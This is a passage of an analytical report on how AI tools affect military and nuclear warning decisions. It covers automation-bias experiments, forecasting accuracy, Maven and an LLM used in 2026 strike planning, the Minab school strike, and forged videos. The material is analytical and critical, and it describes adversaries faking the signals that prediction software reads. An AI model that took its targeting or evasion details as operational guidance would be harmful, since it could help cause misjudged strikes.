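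In the rounds behind these figures, people could check the AI's answer by looking at the aircraft. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which a feature was completely hidden, because nobody could verify the advice. Judging a doubtful missile track is closer to those harder rounds.

The experiment also could not test how people respond when a machine gives no alert or advice. People who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so the results cover only the mistake of following a wrong suggestion. For a filter that hides doubtful tracks, the more relevant mistake is assuming that nothing is there because no alert has appeared.

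### Trusting the machine when it agrees

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because bad advice misled a minority of people in both. It misled about 18 per cent of untrained civilians in the aircraft task, and in Tao's crisis the trusted AI raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points. The cadets did better, but on a task they were good at and could check. An officer who resists a machine's mistake about an aircraft might still accept its mistake about a rival's intentions.

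In both experiments, people also had few prior opinions on the question, whereas officials in a crisis usually have firm views about the rival. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where the European Leadership Network, a group of former and current officials and experts, explored this. Participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers and technology developers. They played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times, first with ordinary intelligence updates, then with added disruptions such as deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation, and finally with software that warned them where bias might enter their decisions.

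Participants said they trusted AI selectively. They welcomed its output when it supported their existing view and tended to set it aside when it did not. One said the AI "confirmed what we were already thinking". They also worried that a leader shown a low probability of conflict might take more risks. Pogrebna and Paul note that, as an exception, people who are unsure of themselves may rely on the machine even when its output surprises them. That would fit Tao's participants, most of whom knew little about the subject.

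Some selective trust is reasonable. An officer who has good grounds to think a rival is calm should demand stronger evidence for an alarming report than for a reassuring one. Selective trust becomes a bias when the officer rejects unwelcome output as unreliable but still counts agreement from the same system as strong support. The system's advice can then only make the officer more certain of what they already believed. The crew of the USS Vincennes may have made a similar mistake when they expected an attack and disregarded correct data.

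The workshop provides little evidence of how common this is. Pogrebna and Paul report what participants said but do not count how often they accepted or rejected the AI's output. Every group also played the three versions in the same order, so any improvement in the last round could have come from practice rather than from the warnings about bias.

Crisis games with experts could provide better evidence. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider runs the best-known series at the Hoover Institution in California, but its published results concern related questions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games she ran with two colleagues, in which military officers, officials and academics managed a crisis. Some groups could hack the rival's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear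 attack. The games show that players will interfere with a rival's command system in a crisis, which could corrupt or cut off its warnings, but they do not show how the rival's officers would respond.

Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), the US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. It tested experts (107 in its first version) and models separately, so it does not show how experts respond to a model's advice. An experiment that gave such experts AI assessments of varying accuracy, some supporting their views and some contradicting them, would test this much more directly.

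### What a stated probability conveys

People can also misunderstand a warning, even when they neither accept nor reject it blindly. Misunderstandings between analysts and leaders usually come from wording. In 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a State Department official had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

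Later experiments found the same problem even when the terms had official definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. Readers tended to interpret such phrases as probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence included the number as well as the words.

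In survey experiments published in 2017, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and two colleagues gave national-security professionals the same assessments in either words or numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, which counts against the common fear that precise figures make leaders reckless. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among the poorer forecasters.

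Tao's results suggest how much the exact figure can matter. Participants' own estimates of the chance of attack correctly predicted whether they would launch in 89 per cent of cases, and launching became more likely than not at an estimate of about 61 per cent. The AI's figure of 67 per cent was just above that point. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for anything between 55 and 80 per cent, so a leader who heard only that word could not tell whether the estimate was above or below 61 per cent. The AI also recommended a strike, so Tao's experiment cannot isolate the effect of the figure.

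Statements of confidence also cause confusion. When American analysts write that they have "high confidence" in a judgement, they are describing the quality of their evidence, so they can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. The confidence score attached to a software alert is usually the probability that the software assigns to its own label. Suppose a program gives "missile" a score of 0.9, an analyst reports this as "high confidence", and a leader takes it to mean that an attack is almost certain. Each step sounds reasonable, but the analyst has turned a single sensor reading into a claim about the whole body of evidence.

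Accuracy figures are just as easy to misread. In a 1978 study, researchers asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. Almost half said that someone who tested positive had a 95 per cent chance of being ill. The correct answer is about 2 per cent. An official could misread a missile-warning system's low false-alarm rate in the same way.

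Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop feared that leaders would take an AI's "likelihood estimates" as objective truth, especially when clear graphics accompanied them. This is plausible, but Pogrebna and Paul did not test it. To test it directly, researchers could give officials the same probability from a human analyst and from a machine, with and without a chart, and then ask how sure they were.

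### How people judge a rival's automation

People also have to judge the other side's machines. A government that believes its rival has handed decisions to a computer may see more danger in a crisis, whether or not the belief is correct. One precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it then could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a launch still required a human to act.

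Schwartz and Horowitz examined how the British public would react to a rival that removed that step. In September 2023 they asked 800 people to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants then read a second version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO did so. Half were told that Putin would make the final decision, and the other half that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack.

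An explicit threat had a large effect, whether it involved an automated system or a decision by Putin. The share of participants who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. In the automated group, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent in the Putin group.

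The wording of this experiment favoured a large difference because it included a line saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for a second survey of about 1,060 people and for a third, in October 2024, of 117 British members of parliament. They report some evidence in all three surveys that automation made the threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

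The politicians are the more interesting case because they are closer to such decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report that MPs were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, although on average they did not think it was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, perhaps because nobody can bargain with a computer, and favoured backing down to avoid the worst outcome. This is possible, but nine points in a group of 117 is only about ten people, so chance may also have played a part.

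Members of the public were also more likely to expect accidental nuclear use from an automated system, but MPs were not. The MPs' view is surprising because the scenario depended on Russian sensors correctly recognising a NATO attack. A false alarm like those in 1979 or 1983 could have started a nuclear war with no officer able to stop it.

The scenario probably overstates the effect, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to decide whether its rival was bluffing, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are very unlikely to share the computer code that could show whether the claim is true. They argue that even a moderate chance that it is true might make some leaders more cautious.

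Instead of becoming more cautious, a government that fears a rival's automated system might put its own forces on alert or consider destroying the system before it can act. The surveys measured whether people would support helping Estonia by force, and the public samples also answered questions about defence spending and disarmament. Nobody asked the MPs whether Britain should raise its own nuclear alert.

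## How accurate conflict forecasts have been

The participants in Tao's experiment had only four past results to judge the AI's advice by. Some real forecasting systems have much longer records, and their makers publish the forecasts and the scores. The best evidence on accuracy comes from these public systems, which mostly predict deaths in civil wars, and from forecasting tournaments.

### From battle deaths to a monthly forecast

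The best-known public system is the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Its main input is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's monthly count of people killed in fighting. The researchers add data that change more slowly, such as measures of political institutions, infant mortality and employment. They train machine-learning models on records going back to 1990 to find which combinations of figures tended to precede more or fewer deaths. The models then estimate deaths for each month up to three years ahead, and the team combines the estimates. The forecasts cover every country and, for Africa and the Middle East, squares of land about 55 kilometres wide.

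ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, forecasts violent events rather than deaths. Its Conflict Alert System predicts the number of events, such as battles, bombings and attacks on civilians, in each province over the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, staff publish new forecasts every week, with upper and lower bounds based on the size of past errors. A battle that kills a thousand people may count as only one event, the same as an exchange of fire that kills nobody.

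Both systems depend heavily on recent violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) reports that a model using only past conflict deaths matched or beat the best existing systems in the paper's tests. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that short-range accuracy came mainly from violence tending to persist and spread to neighbouring areas, and that slow-moving social and economic data added little.

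The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), but because of political sensitivities they rarely tell the researchers how. This makes it hard to know whether the forecasts have ever changed a decision.

### What the scores measure

Suppose that 25 of the world's 200 countries are at war this month. Next month 24 of those wars continue, one ends, and one begins in a country that had been at peace. A forecaster who expects no change names the same 25 countries and is right about 24. Precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of actual wars that the forecaster named) are both 96 per cent, even though the forecaster missed the only new war.

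The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (here 1 for war and 0 for peace). A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The no-change forecaster is completely wrong about two countries out of 200 and scores 0.0100. A rival who makes the same forecasts, but gives ten peaceful countries a 10 per cent chance of war, scores 0.0095 if the new war begins in one of those ten. The scores barely differ, although only the rival gave any warning of the new war.

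Forecasts can include many false alarms even where fighting is already under way. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at most 37 per cent of those predictions were correct. A newer model, ShapeFinder, predicted eight such squares, though its developers chose this example.

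### A simple rule that is hard to beat

The VIEWS team has run two forecasting competitions. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models scored worse than a rule that always predicted no change. In the second, 13 teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*).

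This time the organisers asked for a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of a thousand deaths, and otherwise none, has the same average as the certainty of ten deaths, but the two call for different preparations. The main score, the continuous ranked probability score, extends the Brier score to every possible number of deaths. If a forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual number of deaths.

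Hegre and colleagues first scored simple rules on earlier years, giving each rule data only up to October of the year before. The table shows the country-level scores, and lower scores are better.

| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23 | 121 | 54 | 57 |
| The last known month repeats itself | 9 | 131 | 679 | 158 |
| Each of the country's past 12 months is equally likely | 9 | 124 | 50 | 49 |
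| Random months from any country over 20 years | 22 | 120 | 53 | 56 |

The best of these rules, called Conflictology, takes what happened in a country over the past year as the range of what could happen next. On average, it did only about 13 per cent better than assuming no conflict anywhere. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it did slightly worse.

Hegre and colleagues blame new wars for the poor results of the rule that repeats the last known month. That cannot be the whole explanation, because this rule is penalized no more for missing a new war than a rule that always predicts zero. It can do worse than the zero rule only by predicting deaths that do not occur. Assuming that a war will continue is usually right, but it can produce very large errors when the fighting stops. The 2023 forecasts started from October 2022, and a truce halted the war in Ethiopia's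 Tigray region in early November, so the rule probably projected some of the world's deadliest fighting into a year when it had largely stopped. Conflictology may have lost accuracy in 2022 in the same way, because the Taliban's victory in August 2021 ended most of the fighting in Afghanistan.

In February 2025, with several months of the competition left, Conflictology led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas, according to PRIO. The second-ranked model for countries was based on how they move between conditions such as peace and war. If a country had no battle deaths in the past year, Conflictology gives zero probability to any in the next year, so it could not have warned of a war in a peaceful country.

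### Why the start of a war is harder to forecast

In the VIEWS data, 87 per cent of the monthly counts at country level are zero, as are about 99 per cent of those for the small squares. Countries at war were usually at war the month before. Poverty, protests and weak institutions can persist for decades in a peaceful country without leading to war, so most alarms based on these conditions will be false. Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated models "tend to be surprised" by conflicts in previously peaceful places.

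In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the economists Mueller and Rauh (2022) looked for earlier signs of conflict in the news. They used a program to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, then predicted conflict from changes in the mix of topics. This could give earlier warning because reporting on a country can change before anyone is killed. But it depends on journalists being there to notice, and on a government not hiding its plans.

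Forecasts of past wars also deserve less trust than forecasts published before the event. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon point out that only the predictions on their website since July 2021 are true forecasts. For earlier months, they withheld later data from the model. This is a fair test of the model's calculations, but researchers already know which wars broke out when they choose a model's inputs and design.

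### Language models as forecasters

LLMs can read speeches, news and expert commentary that tables of battle deaths leave out. The main test of their forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from databases, including ACLED's records of violence, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or estimate how likely they are.

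The gap between AI systems and superforecasters has closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model in its sample, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

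The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the newer AI systems have answered different questions, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. A new round with superforecasters is due in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, also argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. One of the market questions, according to its *Not So Fast*, was whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at predicting whether a government will go to war.

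Another problem is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an informal analysis, found that 442 of the forecasters tested by 11 August 2026 had done worse than they would have by copying that price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. A high score may therefore depend heavily on the market price, and in a secret or fast-moving crisis there may be no well-informed price to copy.

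Other tournaments have been less favourable to AI. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) reports that professionals still beat bots in preliminary results for the second quarter of 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus comparison from May 2026 in which AI was approaching the accuracy of the site's users' combined forecast but remained well below that of the professionals. That comparison covered only off-the-shelf models, and systems built for forecasting, like Cassi's, may do better.

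Tests on past events can also overstate how well LLMs forecast, because the outcome may be in a model's training data or turn up in a search. Telling a model to ignore such information does not reliably work, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. The paper also cites a finding that LLMs usually change their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives. This could be dangerous in a crisis, when one report may justify a large change.

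None of these results shows how well LLMs are calibrated on rare events such as the outbreak of war. The Forecasting Research Institute separates its scores by the source of the question, not by how rare the event was, and the Brier score barely penalises poor calibration on rare events. If wars break out in 5 per cent of the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 1 per cent, its average score on those questions is only 0.0016 worse than if it had assigned 5 per cent. This difference is less than a tenth of the earlier gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, even though the model has understated the probability of war by a factor of five.

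As with false-alarm rates, testing such low probabilities takes many cases. Researchers would need at least 59 independent cases without a war to be 95 per cent confident that wars given a 1 per cent chance happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Questions about the same crisis are not independent, because a single decision to attack could settle dozens of them.

### Sudden crises between states

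Wars between states are much rarer than civil wars, so a model trained on all armed conflict learns mostly from civil wars. ACLED's system learns only from events since January 2018. No tournament can score forecasts of nuclear war, because no crisis has ended in one.

Battle deaths are also a poor measure of danger in a confrontation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, hostile fire killed one American pilot, so a system that predicted almost no deaths would have scored very well, even though this was one of the most dangerous months of the Cold War. Teams in the VIEWS competition also had no data for the two months before the first month they had to predict, and a crisis could begin and end within those two months.

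States preparing a surprise attack also try to look peaceful. Before attacking Israel in October 1973, Egypt presented its build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise, and it had held many real exercises there before. A model trained on those exercises would probably have predicted another one. A government that knows which signs its rival's software uses can hide or fake them, so a model that has forecast civil wars accurately may be less accurate when a state is trying to deceive it.

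A warning can also change the event it predicts. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 after signs of an Egyptian attack, and no attack came. The warning may have been false, or the mobilisation may have helped to deter or delay one. Someone scoring the forecast would record a false alarm in either case.

Acting on warnings can distort the forecasts of a system that learns from its results. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 crises a 30 per cent chance of war, and governments that act on the warnings prevent 10 of the 30 expected wars. Only 20 occur, so the forecasts look too high. If engineers lower them to 20 per cent and officials then stop acting, the number of wars rises back to 30 per 100 crises.

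The opposite error, in which a false warning leads to the war it predicted, is more dangerous. If one state mobilises because of the warning, its rival mobilises in response and war follows, the warning will be recorded as a success, and a model trained on those records will learn to issue similar warnings. To find such cases, researchers would need to know what each government did after a warning and what its rival saw. VIEWS's developers seldom learn this even about their own users.

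GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* notes that publishing a prediction can influence public feeling and government decisions, or reveal the point at which outsiders are likely to intervene. Keeping a forecast secret avoids some of these effects, but it also prevents others from checking whether the forecast was right.

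## Reports from recent wars and crises

Unlike forecasting tournaments, wars test intelligence systems against an enemy who is trying to hide. But governments decide what information to release, and most of what they and their officials have disclosed about AI in recent wars concerns choosing targets rather than detecting attacks.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's drone-video programme, Project Maven. The system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

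Defense One (2026) describes the work that Maven speeds up. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that must not be struck. Specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

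Maven includes an LLM, Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises newspaper reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance, supplied coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes. The reports do not make clear whether Claude or other software performed each step. According to Jewish World Review's *war games*, a Central Command spokesman described a smaller role, in which AI initially screened data and human analysts did the verification.

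Most claims about speed come from people with an interest in the system's success. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not name the tools. Officials involved in a later Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that much of the work on target lists had gone from taking hours to taking several minutes. Neither account comes with published timings, and the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense (2026) specific examples from Iran.

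The best-known figure predates the war. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues describe the same work as a hundredfold saving in time, but CSET's figure is for staff.

Claims about how much Maven increased the number of targets struck also conflict. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper called the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he was counting targets, his comparison implies that American forces struck about 500 in the first 24 hours of that war without Maven, which would make the increase about twofold.

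A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared target lists beforehand, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. By 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The count does not show how many of those targets planners had identified correctly.

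One claimed benefit of AI is faster warning for pilots. An official named Conley told Military Times that nine crew members had used AI "bots" to convert data to a lower classification level and send it to aircraft cockpits within two to three seconds. He said this had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. That is plausible, since a pilot who learns of a threat sooner has more time to avoid it, but he did not say how many aircraft were saved or compare the results with flights that lacked the tool.

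### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The most detailed count comes from the Minab prosecutor, who in early April listed 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Iranian state media had earlier given higher figures, including 168 and 175. UN investigators also report more than 150 dead, including around 120 schoolchildren, but their numbers come from Iranian officials and so do not independently confirm the prosecutor's count.

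The Pentagon began a full investigation in March and had not released the result by mid-October, when officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The only public information about its findings comes from unnamed officials, who agree that old data played a large part. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Central Command set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

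Commercial satellite images support this account. They show a wall separating the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the information did not reach the people who chose the target years later.

Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council offer a partly different explanation. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, and that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and judged that the failure went beyond negligence.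 The US government rejects their report.

An outdated record of a building and an unverified report about a person are different errors, but both could have contributed. If the database still listed the school as a military site, a report that a commander was there would have seemed more believable than it should have. The Pentagon's full report might show which error mattered more.

The evidence of an AI role is weaker. Bloomberg's sources said that planners had entered the site into Maven under its old classification, that it came up as a recommended target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff relied too much on the software. The officials could not explain why some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. That expectation would be a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

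But the mistaken classification was years old, so the strike could have happened without an AI system misidentifying the building. No public evidence shows that Claude or any other model proposed the school as a target based on its own reading of the data. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, which suggests software could have helped catch the error.

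The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, including from ten people to one at Central Command, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Nobody can tell from the public record how much difference less trust in Maven would have made, because old data, a rushed schedule and missing reviewers were also factors.

### From targeting errors to warning errors

Agahi treats Minab as an example of what could go wrong if nuclear decision-makers relied on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The comparison holds for the data and the haste. Warning of preparations for an attack uses many of the same satellite images, databases and fusion programs. If a record wrongly listed a depot as a missile garrison, ordinary lorries there could look like launchers moving out. A correction in an unconnected system would not help, just as it did not help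 in Minab.

Targeting staff, however, ask what a building is, which a visit or a good photograph can usually settle, whereas warning staff ask whether an attack is under way or what a rival intends to do. Lawyers and weapons specialists review targets and staff check them against lists of protected sites, sometimes over weeks. With a missile warning, officers have only minutes to check a second type of sensor and confer. An outdated database could mislead targeting staff without affecting a radar that is tracking a missile.

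Acceptable error rates also differ between targeting and missile warning. If a targeting staff had been wrong about one target in a thousand, it would have struck about 13 wrong sites in the first 38 days in Iran. If American missile-warning crews wrongly reported one in a thousand of their 6,500 potential events a month as attacks, they would raise six or seven false alarms a month. Even a good targeting record therefore cannot establish that similar software is reliable enough for warning.

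Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza has led to a similar dispute about human checks. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

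Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They base this on a single later newspaper report, so the question remains open. If they are right, the choice of confidence threshold was an important decision, and a stricter rule would have made more difference than a more attentive officer at the screen.

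### Missed warnings in Israel and Kuwait

The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 is a more direct case, because Israeli intelligence was supposed to warn of it. Many critics blame the failure to do so on reliance on technology. Israel had built a barrier around Gaza with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns, and had kept relatively few soldiers behind it. Hamas used drones to disable cameras, communications towers and guns in the first minutes. The New York Times reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios about a year earlier because it considered this a waste of effort.

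Strong evidence indicates that technology was not the main problem. More than a year in advance, Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack, which the Israelis called Jericho Wall. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a senior officer dismissed the warning as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual training. On the night before the attack, Israeli services noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, but no attack had followed similar activations earlier.

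The Israeli army's inquiry, summarised in February 2025, mainly blamed the failure to foresee the October 2023 attack on a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. That November, a panel of retired officers that reviewed the army's investigations reached a similar view, and found that the army had failed to issue a warning despite having high-quality intelligence. The army appointed both groups, but their conclusion deserves some trust because it embarrasses the army's commanders.

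The two explanations are compatible. Officers who believed that Hamas was deterred had a reason to listen less and to trust the barrier more. The barrier made that mistaken belief seem safe because it seemed to limit the damage if they were wrong. More AI might have connected the July exercise to the captured plan, but the analyst had already done so, and her superiors did not believe her. No published finding shows that an AI system issued or suppressed a warning.

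Early warning failed American forces in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, the second day of the Iran war. Soldiers at Port Shuaiba had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 the loudspeaker announced an all-clear, and about 20 minutes later an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them. An Army review found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

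CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that soldiers at the site told the network they had seen American intelligence before the war that put it on an Iranian target list. They therefore had a general warning of danger to the site but no warning of the particular attack. An empty radar screen is good evidence of safety only if the radar would have shown the threat. The published accounts do not mention AI in the decision to sound the all-clear. A program that assessed the same radar data could have repeated the error unless its designers had accounted for what the radar was likely to miss.

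### Predicting launches before they happen

Some officials want warning to begin before a missile leaves the ground. The Pentagon calls measures taken before a launch "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. They include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account, traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. It argues that AI is becoming part of the systems meant to predict launches.

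The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, an AI company with a $200 million Air Force contract. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, wrote that it had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security services. The company's system reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

A success rate of 78 per cent is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing what was predicted. A prediction that a missile brigade will stay in its barracks tomorrow is easy to make and usually right. The 7,000 errors could include every prediction of an attack or none of them. Rhombus also reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government, but this does not show that it can predict them.

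Prediction could calm a crisis as well as inflame it. Rhombus officials say they helped ease a confrontation between India and Pakistan by recognising that movements at Pakistani bases were harmless, although an observer might have taken them for nuclear preparations. The magazine does not report confirmation from either government.

A rival has reason to see a system that predicts missile launches as preparation for a first strike, because the same data help to target the launchers. The Trump administration's 2019 missile-defence review treated attacks on missiles before launch as part of defence, alongside interceptors and the protection of likely targets. Laura Grego, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability, even if its owner called it defence.

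The American government can reply that it would strike only if an attack were about to happen. Its rival cannot verify that intention, and would also have to trust that the prediction was correct. A mistaken strike on launchers could start a war. Before a launch, radar has no missile to detect, so the judgement depends mainly on what the rival seems to intend. Once a strike has destroyed a launcher, nobody can find out whether its crew would have fired. The rival may also disperse its missiles earlier in a crisis, which would escalate the crisis further and give the prediction software more activity to report.

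### Forged and manipulated inputs

An enemy can also feed false evidence to the people or the software making an assessment. On 16 March 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a fake video on a Ukrainian television station's website. It appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. His head did not match his body well, and the voice sounded wrong. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video rejecting the fake. There is no sign that any unit surrendered because of it.

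In September 2024 Ben Cardin, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him on political questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. He ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

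During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a manipulated video appeared to show the Pakistani military's spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter aircraft. Several Indian news outlets repeated the claim before fact-checkers traced the footage to an older press conference. In parliament some days after the ceasefire of 10 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted praise for his country's air force from what he took to be a British newspaper's front page. Journalists at the Pakistani newspaper Dawn showed that the page was forged. The forgery could not have affected the decision to stop fighting, which had already been made, but it had reached an official who helped to manage the crisis.

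An important video from the war with Iran turned out to be real. It showed a missile diving towards the compound in Minab and was released by the Iranian news agency Mehr. The investigative group Bellingcat matched the scene to its location, and a weapons specialist identified the missile as a Tomahawk, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). An analyst who had dismissed the video because it came from an Iranian agency would have rejected good evidence. It is not publicly known whether forged images or recordings reached commanders on either side.

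None of these fakes is known to have changed a military decision. That is only mildly reassuring, because successful fakes are less likely to become known. A deceived government may never discover the forgery, or may keep the discovery secret. There was also time to expose these fakes. Zelensky could respond within hours, but a president deciding whether to launch missiles would have only minutes.

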